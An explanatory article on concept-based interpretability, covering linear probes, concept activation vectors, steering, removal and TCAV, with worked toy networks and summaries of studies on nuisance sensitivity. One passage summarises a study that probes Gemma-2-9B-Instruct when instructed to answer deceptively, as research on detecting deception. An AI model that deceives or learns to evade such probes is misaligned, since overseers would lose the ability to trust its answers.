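# Testing whether human-chosen concepts match a model's internal distinctions

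## What it means for a concept to be a model's own variable

Concept-based interpretability researchers look inside trained neural networks for ideas people already have names for. A dermatologist may want to know whether a skin-cancer classifier responds to the rulers that appear in clinical photographs. A safety researcher may want to find what changes inside a chatbot when it declines a request. In both cases a person chooses the concept, supplies examples of it, and searches the network's internal numbers for a matching pattern. These searches usually find a match, but interpreting it is much harder, because a pattern can match a human concept closely and still play no part in the network's answers.

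A concept is a model's own variable if two conditions both hold: the network computes a quantity corresponding to the concept, and the rest of its computation depends on that quantity.

### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of *layers*. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. The last list is the output, which in an image classifier contains one score for each class. The list that a layer computes for one input is the *activation*, written h. ViT-B/32, a standard vision model, has twelve layers and represents each patch of the image with 768 numbers, so the activation for one patch is a point in 768-dimensional space.

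A *direction* is a vector v of length one in that space. The *projection* of an activation h onto v is v·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. This number is the input's *score* on the direction. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2. The activation splits into a part along v, which is the score times v, or (1.2, 1.6), and a remainder at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6).

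The interest in directions comes from the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that concepts form linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) in a model's representations. A single direction is the simplest case.

The usual tool for finding a concept in a model's activations is the *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher runs inputs with and without the concept through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of those activations. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures the concept's *decodability* at that layer. Alain and Bengio probed successive layers for the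 classes the network was trained to predict, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in later layers.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of classifier and the labelled data as well as on the network. For instance, a probe for a grammatical property can score well by memorising which words have it. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give each word a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels.

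Probing leaves the network unchanged. Three further operations test how the output responds to changes in the activation. Here f(h) is the output as a function of the activation h at the chosen layer, so f represents everything the later layers do.

- The *directional derivative* is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along v. It is the limit of [f(h + εv) − f(h)]/ε as ε shrinks to zero, which equals ∇f(h)·v, the projection of the output's gradient onto v. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made this the basis of testing with concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to a user's examples.
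- *Steering* replaces h with h + αv while the network runs. The number α sets the strength of the push.
- *Removal* replaces h with h − (v·h)v. It subtracts the part along v and keeps the remainder, so every input ends up with a score of zero.

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, list steering ("linear addition") and removal ("vector rejection") among the standard ways of editing activations. They note that both assume the concept lies along a line. If it does not, the edit can still be computed, but it does not add or delete the concept.

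### Four claims that sound alike

"The model represents stripes" can mean any of the following.

1. The concept is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
2. The output is sensitive to the direction: it changes when someone moves the activation along v.
3. The model relies on the direction: on ordinary inputs, which nobody has edited, its output depends on the score along v.
4. The direction is specific to the concept: it carries stripes, and not some other attribute that tends to accompany stripes.

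A network can be sensitive to changes along a direction in its activations without relying on that direction. It may respond strongly to a push along a direction in which its activations hardly vary on real inputs, and such a direction explains nothing about its normal behaviour. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, treats steerability as showing whether the model uses a signal for its decisions. Its example is to edit the activation so that the probe's estimate of a red mug's height increases, then see whether the robot reaches higher. A positive result would establish that the robot is sensitive to the signal, but not that the unedited robot uses it to find the mug. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.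 They say that steering identifies a "control handle", while claiming that a model represents a concept asserts an internal variable through which the computation passes.

The same group looked at how often the wording of published claims goes beyond the evidence. They graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on both what the method could establish and what the sentence seemed to assert. About half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The grading depended on assigning causal strength to common verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use out of habit, so the figure is better evidence of loose language than of wrong results.

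Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions about brains. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four aspects of representation: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but no linear readout can recover it until later stages have transformed the signal. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze wall in a readable format even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria for language models, which require both that an activation pattern carry information about a feature and that the system use that information for its task. *Artificial Neural Nets and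 the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) requires both coactivation with the concept and the concept's functional role.

Specificity is the hardest of the four to get from any of these lists. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small element of texture, so correlation alone cannot show which of them the cell represents.

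A concept can also be decodable from activations that don't affect the output, or harder to decode from activations that do. Huang and Chang (2025) found both cases in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a ViT-B/32 they had trained to count black shapes on a white grid. They probed each layer for the count. They also used activation patching, copying activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe on an image patch containing a shape recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that patch's activation did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but swapping activations did change the answer. When they replaced a square's activation in a one-shape image with the same square's activation from a two-shape image, the answer went from 1 to 2.

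However, the middle-layer patches did not cleanly encode the count. In a three-shape example, swapping a single patch in a similar way raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. These results come from one small model on an artificial task, but they are enough to rule out treating probe accuracy as a rough proxy for influence.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, a and b. Across inputs, both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so an input with a high a nearly always has a high b. The later layers compute 3a and never use b. A researcher who cannot see this formula wants to know whether the network uses the concept "b is positive".

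The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. When b is positive, it averages about 0.80, and a averages 0.9 times that, or 0.72. The negative examples have the same means with opposite signs. The difference is about (1.44, 1.60), and scaling it to length one gives v ≈ (0.67, 0.74).

This direction decodes the concept well. The score 0.67a + 0.74b has a correlation of 0.977 with b, and two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. The sign of the score therefore gives the right label for about 93% of inputs.

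The output is also sensitive to v. The gradient of 3a is (3, 0) for every input, so the derivative along v is 3 × 0.67, or about 2.0. Steering with strength α raises every output by about 2.0α.

Removing the part along v also has a large effect. It changes the first number from a to 0.55a − 0.50b, so the output becomes roughly 1.66a − 1.49b. Because a and b rise and fall together, the two terms nearly cancel, and the output's standard deviation drops from 3 to about 0.7.

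Now leave a alone and change b. Set it to 5, or to −5. The output is still 3a.

So the direction passes on decodability, sensitivity and reliance, even though the network does not use the concept. It fails on specificity. The output follows a, and v contains much of a because most examples with positive b also have positive a. The sign of the same score labels "a is positive" correctly for 92% of inputs. The researcher's choice of labels is the only reason to call v the "b" direction.

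Removal is often the test that people trust most. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Amnesic Probing* to address the weakness of probes. They deleted a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and checked whether its word predictions got worse. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

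In the two-number network, deleting v removes b completely. The positive and negative examples then have the same mean, and a theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows that in this case no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the activation. Here the remainder is also statistically independent of b, so a nonlinear classifier would fail too. But the deletion also removed most of a, which is why the output collapsed. The edited network also depends on b, with a weight of −1.49, while the original did not depend on b at all.

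A different fitting method leads to the opposite conclusion. The line b = 0 separates the two groups of examples without error, so an ideal linear classifier, given enough data, learns the direction (0, 1).

| | Difference of class means (0.67, 0.74) | Ideal linear classifier (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on "b is positive" | 93% | 100% |
| Derivative of the output | 2.0 | 0 |
| Output's standard deviation after removal (3 before) | 0.7 | 3 |
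| Best possible accuracy on "b is positive" after removal | 50% | 86% |

Both columns use the same network, concept and examples. The last row shows that the classifier's direction has its own limitation, because removing that direction leaves a in place, and a still predicts the sign of b for 86% of inputs.

Classifiers can also find the wrong direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, built a two-dimensional example in which the concept shifts activations along one axis while unrelated noise spreads them along a slanted line. The classifier tilts away from the true axis to avoid the noise, while the mean difference recovers that axis. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same problem for a "truth" direction in language models, and found that mean-difference directions had more causal influence on the output than those from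 logistic regression, a common linear classifier.

The two lessons are compatible. In both examples, the unwanted attribute varies independently of the concept, so it averages out. In the two-number network, a rises and falls with the concept, so averaging keeps it. Marks and Tegmark also give a version of their probe that corrects the mean difference for how the activations vary together within each class. On the two-number network, this version returns exactly (0, 1). The better method depends on how the unwanted attribute relates to the labels, which researchers seldom know in advance for a real network.

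*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the basic point with an earlier, simpler example. Its network adds three integers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third, and a further unit holds the full total, which is all that reaches the output. A probe reads the partial sum perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit has no influence on the answer. The derivative at that unit is zero, which reveals that the network doesn't use it. The correlated version is harder to diagnose because the fitted direction mixes the unused number with the one the network uses, so the derivative and removal also mislead.

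### The same problem in full-sized networks

Nobody can read a formula like 3a off a real network, but researchers can control what a network had the chance to learn. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without an artifact, the dark surround of a microscope lens. They then audited it on images into which they had pasted the artifact, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier stayed the same, but the linear probe's importance score for the artifact rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total across eighteen concepts and classes. Two kinds of concept activation vector also gave the artifact substantial importance.

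The group's own method divides a layer's variance among all the concepts at once, and it attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the artifact. The experiment does not rule out that a dark ring disturbs the classifier in a way nobody trained into it, but it shows that changing the mix of audit images can make a concept seem more important even when the model stays the same.

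The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode the relation between a term and its parent category. In two Llama models, decoding the relation worked fairly well, and so did changing the predicted word by editing along the fitted directions. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well, but the edits changed predictions only weakly. Results from a method checked on one model may therefore mean something different on another.

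In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns features without concept labels. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

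Part of that contrast comes from the method itself, since the sensitivity ranking uses the same True/False margin that determines whether an answer has flipped. When the group ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. The weak overlap between the two lists is a more robust finding. It shows that much of this probe's reading comes from features that have little effect on the answer.

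### Finding concepts or building them in

All these examples start with a network that has already been trained. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2017 that one can either interpret a model after training or use only models that are interpretable by design. Working after training lets a user test any concept on any network without changing the network, but it leaves the uncertainty illustrated by the two-number network.

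The other route is to train the network to have the concepts. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts its answer from them. This used to be practical mainly for small classifiers with hand-labelled concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have since trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a layer through which the concepts' contributions to each output add up exactly. Their argument for this approach starts from the point that a probe can show that information is present in a network, but nothing in ordinary training makes the network use that information in its prediction.

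Building concepts into a model changes which of the four claims is in doubt. If the model computes its answer from numbers labeled with concepts, the designer knows from the architecture that the answer depends on those numbers. The designer still has to test whether the number labeled "striped" represents stripes and nothing else, because training only pushes it to predict the label, and an attribute that usually accompanies stripes can help with that.

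## Turning a concept into a direction, and what the direction measures

A *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is the direction that separates a network's activations for examples of a concept from its activations for comparison examples. Fitting a CAV always returns a vector, even if the network has nothing that corresponds to the concept. What the vector measures depends on the researcher's choice of examples, comparison examples, layer and fitting method.

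### How to build a concept activation vector

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, set out the standard steps. For "striped" in an image classifier, they are:

1. Collect n images that show stripes. Labelled concept images are scarce. In Broden, a widely used collection, a typical concept has about 50.
2. Collect N comparison images, usually at random from the network's training data.
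3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Logistic regression, for example, estimates the probability that an activation h came from a striped image as σ(β·h + α), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights β and the constant α.
5. Scale β to length one. This is the CAV.

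The classifier's boundary is the set of points where β·h + α = 0. Moving along the boundary leaves β·h unchanged, so β is perpendicular to it. A vector perpendicular to the boundary is called its *normal vector*. β points towards the striped side.

A researcher can also skip the classifier and use the difference of means, which takes a single pass through the data.

### What each choice contributes

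The comparison images are a random sample, so a colleague who draws different images will get a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this spread by adding up the variances of the vector's entries over repeated draws. They proved that for logistic regression, under some mild conditions on the activations, the total shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison images. With subtracted means, this happens because the striped mean stays fixed and the mean of N independent draws has 1/N times the variance of a single draw. Ten times as many comparison images cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Their experiments on images, text, tables and image-text models followed the same pattern as N rose from 10 to 300.

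Adding comparison images removes only this sampling noise. The vector converges to a limit that depends on where those images come from. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that researchers choose this source rather arbitrarily and that earlier work had mostly ignored its influence. When the vector is a difference of means, its limit is the true mean of the concept activations minus the true mean of the comparison activations. Switching to another source therefore shifts the vector by the difference between the two sources' means, however large N is. Other fitting methods share this dependence. The paper shows that FastCAV, a recent method, gives exactly the same direction as subtraction when the two sets are equal in size, and that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, approaches that direction as the penalty grows.

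The comparison set can also change what the classifier has to learn. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built vectors for clinical features of skin lesions, such as streaks, which experts had labelled as regular, irregular or absent. The classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy when the comparison images were random lesions, and 60–75% when they were images labelled "absent". But a classifier can separate irregular streaks from no streaks by detecting streaks of any kind, so the vector with the higher accuracy may have little to do with irregularity.

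Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, make a similar point about emotions in language models. Contrasting "calm" with the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, gives a direction that largely measures pleasant versus unpleasant. Contrasting calm with anxiety gives a different direction. They conclude that specifying a direction requires naming both a concept and its opposite.

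The concept examples matter just as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with each of two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC was 0.92 on one collection and 0.88 on the other. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine below 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). For "rock" the cosine was slightly negative. The group suspected that differences between the collections were responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

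Two vectors with a low cosine can still give similar scores. In the two-number network described earlier, the directions for a and b are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Sampling noise also lowers cosines well before it hurts accuracy. When Scherbakov and colleagues fitted concept vectors from only eight stories on each side, the median AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two independently fitted vectors had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. So the two "rock" vectors might rank most images similarly, but they would still give different results in anything computed from the vector itself, such as a directional derivative or an edit to the activations.

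Nicolson and colleagues examined three further influences, partly with Elements, a set of synthetic images in which they controlled every shape, colour and texture.

**Layer.** Suppose f turns the activations of one layer into those of a later layer. Vectors v₁ and v₂ in the two layers are equivalent if adding v₁ before f always has the same effect as adding v₂ after it: f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ for every h. The group proved that this requires f to be linear apart from a part that repeats with period v₁, which real layers are very unlikely to satisfy. For example, a common type of unit outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing, while adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, so no single v₂ can match both cases. In one network trained on Elements, shape vectors had over 93% accuracy at every layer, but the vectors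 for "cross" at two neighbouring layers implied opposite effects on the same class.

**Entanglement.** The group trained three networks on versions of Elements that differed only in how "red" and "triangle" were associated. When the two were independent, their vectors showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine was slightly positive, and when red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were almost the same. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosines, so a high score for "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green". In the network where only triangles were red, the class "striped triangle" also seemed to respond to "red", although colour was irrelevant to that class. The network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, so it probably did not use colour, but a network can give some weight to a redundant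 cue without making mistakes.

If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left of the image, the vector represents "stripes on the left". In a convolutional network, activations keep the layout of the image, so a researcher can check for this by plotting the size of the vector's entries at each location.

### Why accuracy does not identify the concept

The standard check on a CAV is how accurately it classifies new examples. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short example of why this check cannot establish what the vector measures. In the example, T is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and N is coded the same way for the food. The example compares two scores, T and T + 0.5N.

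| Service (T) | Food (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores put every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. A cutoff of 0.75 classifies every review correctly with either score. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, the first score doesn't change and the second changes by 0.5. Any score T + αN with α between 0 and 1 also has an AUROC of 1 and changes with the food sentence. Klein calls N a *nuisance*, meaning an attribute distinct from the target concept but possibly correlated with it.

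A better test set would not help here. Accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff a review falls, so the second score is perfect whether or not good food and good service occur together in the test reviews.

A probe may reach high accuracy by memorising its labels, and Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to address this. Memorising is easy when there are many more activation values than examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 object concepts in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. Every probe separated its training images without error. Control tasks and testing on new images can both detect memorisation, but neither detects a nuisance, because a nuisance is present in the activations and predicts the labels.

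Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept from such attributes alone. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse". They then trained a second probe to separate images without horses that the first had wrongly accepted from ordinary images without horses. When they tested both kinds of probe on real images of the concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%. The mean cosine between the two probes' vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting.

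Some of that similarity follows from the design, since the standard probe picked the images used to train the second one. The group's other test does not have this problem. They cut the objects out of the test images and placed them on random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Pasted objects look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop. But probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. They were much less accurate than the standard probes on the normal images, but more accurate on the altered ones. Choosing a probe by its accuracy on the normal images would therefore have favored the one that depended more on the background.

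More training data helped only some fitting methods. Classifiers could adjust when the data included a few horses away from pasture. Directions computed by subtracting one mean from another barely improved, because a few exceptions hardly change an average.

### Changing only the nuisance

Klein measured this problem in text by editing the nuisance while leaving the target unchanged. The study used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and four pairs of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target was the opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. In Amazon reviews, the target was negative sentiment, and the nuisance was either negation words such as "not" or first-person words such as "I".

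For each combination, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, varying the layer, the fitting method (such as subtracted means or logistic regression) and its settings. Klein kept the language models the same and varied how often the target and nuisance matched in the probes' training data. In the correlated version they matched 90% of the time, so 90% of the surgeons might be men and 90% of the nurses women. In the decorrelated version they matched 50% of the time, which made them unrelated.

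As far as possible, the edits changed only the nuisance attribute. Crowd workers had already rewritten the food opinions in the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset. A language model made the other edits, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails" to remove a negation, or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend" to add the first person. To guard against edits that changed more than intended, Klein kept an edit only if two language-model judges accepted it, and also ran *placebo* edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and changed neither attribute.

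Klein then divided the average change in the probe's score by the gap between the target's two classes. A result of 0 means the nuisance edits did not shift the score on average, and a result of 1 means they shifted it as far as moving from one class to the other. The table gives the range of results for probes that were trained on correlated data and had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

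| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service opinion | Food opinion | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For Qwen, changing only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on which of the equally accurate probes was used. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1% to 6%. The restaurant figures are based on the fewest edits, 86 of an original 210, because the judges rejected the rest. Filtering the edits more or less strictly changes the exact percentages but hardly changes the order of the probes.

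Among reasonably accurate probes, higher AUROC did not reliably go with lower nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting.

Comparing the two Amazon nuisances shows that the probe's training examples created the association, rather than the probe picking up one already present in the language. In ordinary reviews, negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. If the association came from the language, negation edits should affect the probes more than first-person edits. But when Klein made each nuisance match the target 90% of the time, first-person edits moved the typical score by 0.12 to 0.17, and negation edits by 0.05 to 0.06. The comparison is imperfect because replacing "not good" with "bad" can also sharpen an opinion, but the first-person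 result does not depend on those edits.

Decorrelating the training data removed most of the systematic effect. For the biographies and both Amazon settings, the average shift among the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28. Individual restaurant reviews still shifted by a median of about a quarter of the class gap, but in both directions, so their shifts offset each other in the average.

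A short calculation shows where the remaining sensitivity can come from. Suppose the target adds a vector u to the activation and the nuisance adds a vector w, both of length one and with cosine c between them. Suppose the two attributes match in a fraction ρ of the training examples, and write k for 2ρ − 1, which is 0 for unrelated attributes and 1 for ones that always match. The nuisance is then present in a fraction ρ of the positive examples and 1 − ρ of the negative ones, so subtracting the means gives the direction u + kw. A nuisance edit moves the score on this direction by c + k, and changing the target moves it by 1 + kc. The sensitivity is therefore

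(c + k) / (1 + kc).

If u and w are at right angles, correlated training with ρ = 0.9 gives a sensitivity of 0.8. Klein found about 0.75 for all the standard methods in a simulation of this kind. If training is decorrelated, k is 0 and the sensitivity equals c. Balancing the training set cannot remove this sensitivity, because the two attributes push the activation in overlapping directions. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83, perhaps because both reflect general approval. This overlap roughly predicted how sensitive the subtracted means were to food. Logistic regression, which can tilt away from an overlapping direction, was much less sensitive to food.

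Psychologists who design tests distinguish *convergent* evidence, which shows that a score responds to what it is supposed to measure, from *discriminant* evidence, which shows that it doesn't respond to something else when the target is held fixed. Klein also collected convergent evidence for the restaurant probes, using edits that changed only the opinion of the service. The most accurate probes all responded strongly to these edits, moving by 84% to 119% of the class gap. Their response to food edits ranged from slightly negative to 89%, so a probe that responds properly to the right concept can still respond almost as much to the wrong one.

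A researcher who knows what the nuisance is can choose a better probe without making any edits. Klein scored each probe only on examples where target and nuisance disagreed, such as reviews with good service and bad food, and chose the probe that did best. This reduced nuisance sensitivity in the three settings where it had been high, and lowered AUROC by an average of at most 0.012. Adding probes fitted after removing the nuisance's direction helped further. In Qwen, the gender sensitivity of the selected occupation probe fell from 0.22 to 0.03, and the food sensitivity of the service probe fell from 0.69 to 0.34.

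All of this requires someone to think of the nuisance and label it, and missing one can lead to serious errors. In another test, on online comments, Klein trained toxicity probes on data in which toxic comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes then tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. For this reason, Klein treats passing a nuisance test as necessary but not sufficient for *construct validity*, which means that the evidence supports reading the score as a measurement of the named concept.

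### Are warmth and empathy separate directions?

Another way to control nuisances is to have examples written for the purpose. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing one side and 1,000 expressing the other. Each story had a counterpart on the other side with the same characters and situation, and the stories spanned five languages and ten genres. The researchers then subtracted one side's mean activation from the other's to get a vector for each pair.

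Good convergent evidence supports these vectors. The group searched real conversations and web pages for the texts that scored highest on each vector, and a language-model judge found that about half of those texts contained a passage clearly expressing the concept. The vectors also seem to capture more than a few telltale words. The group took ten pairs, replaced the 60 most distinctive words in the English stories with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place", and refitted the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals.

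However, matching the characters and situation does not separate concepts that naturally occur together. A character written to be warm will usually also be empathetic. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 (an angle of about 19 degrees) with the vector for empathy versus indifference, and 0.850 with the vector for care versus harm. The median over all the other concepts was 0.163, or about 81 degrees.

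Two vectors this close might be the same direction measured twice with some noise. To test this, the group split each concept's stories into two halves and fitted a vector to each. The two vectors agreed closely, with a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, or an angle of about 6 degrees. The group then estimated the noise in a vector fitted to all the stories and compared it with the distance to the nearest other concept. They measured that distance between vectors from different halves so that shared noise would not make two concepts look alike. For every concept in all three models tested, the distance was more than 2.4 times the noise.

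This shows that the warmth stories and the empathy stories have reliably different average activations. It is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes warmth from empathy. Two large sets of stories written from different instructions will differ in many small ways, such as vocabulary or typical plots, and with enough stories any consistent difference in the activations becomes measurable. Splitting the stories in half cannot show whether these small differences are the cause, because they appear in both halves.

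When the group fitted the same concept separately to each language model's stories, the two vectors had a median cosine of about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. So for a typical concept, changing which model wrote the stories moves the vector further than the 19 degrees between warmth and empathy. Each vector still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC above 0.99, so the change again did not show up in accuracy. This does not prove that the gap between warmth and empathy is an artefact, since changing the model might shift both vectors together and leave the gap intact.

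A more direct test would use stories in which a character has one trait without the other, such as a brusque doctor who understands what a patient fears, or a friendly host who fails to notice that a guest is upset. If the warmth score follows the friendliness and the empathy score follows the understanding, the model's activations separate the two concepts as people do. If both scores rise and fall together, the 19 degrees probably reflect how the stories were written.

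## Testing whether a prediction is sensitive to a concept

*Testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, measures whether a network's "zebra" score would rise or fall if its activations moved slightly along the CAV for "striped". The CAV alone cannot show whether stripes affect zebra predictions, because fitting it does not involve the class "zebra". Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for people with little knowledge of machine learning, and in some cases it needed only 30 example images.

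### From a derivative to a test

For "striped" and "zebra", the procedure is:

1. Fit a CAV v for "striped" at one layer.
2. Run a zebra image through the network and compute the derivative of the zebra score along v, which is ∇f(h)·v.
3. Do the same for every zebra image. The share of images with a positive derivative is the *TCAV score*. A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" nearly always raises the zebra score, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.
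4. Draw a new random set of comparison images, refit the vector and recompute the score. Kim and colleagues typically did this 500 times.
5. Use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean of these scores differs from 0.5 in either direction.

Suppose, for example, that the layer's activation is two numbers, p and q, and the later layers compute the zebra score as 2p − q². The gradient is (2, −2q), so it differs between images with different q. The derivative along v = (0.6, 0.8) is 1.2 − 1.6q. Refitting v with other comparison images might tilt it by 3.5 degrees, to (0.55, 0.835).

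| Zebra image | q | Derivative, first fit | Derivative, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2.80 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 2 | −2.00 | −2.24 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The small tilt hardly changes the derivatives, but it flips the sign for image 4 and lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6. If half of 500 refits gave 0.8 and half gave 0.6, the mean would be 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.1. The standard error would be 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the mean would be about 45 standard errors above 0.5.

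### Captions, saliency maps and eye scans

Kim and colleagues first tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. Many results were expected, such as "red" mattering for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Others pointed to bias, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron". But expected results are weak evidence for a method, because the network may not work as people expect.

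They therefore built a case in which they roughly knew what the network used. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both to classify an image. To find out which, they tested each network on images without captions. High accuracy meant that the network had learned to use the picture.

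For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all of them. For cucumbers, the less reliable a network's captions were, the higher its accuracy without captions and its TCAV score for the picture.

This is evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, but the conditions were favourable. The caption examples had all their other pixels shuffled, so the caption vector could not pick up the look of a cab. If someone tested "striped" with ordinary photographs, the vector could also pick up whatever else tends to appear with stripes.

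The same networks were used to compare TCAV with *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Fifty online workers each looked at maps from one network and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study shows that these saliency maps misled people, but the workers did not see TCAV scores, so it did not test how well they would have interpreted them.

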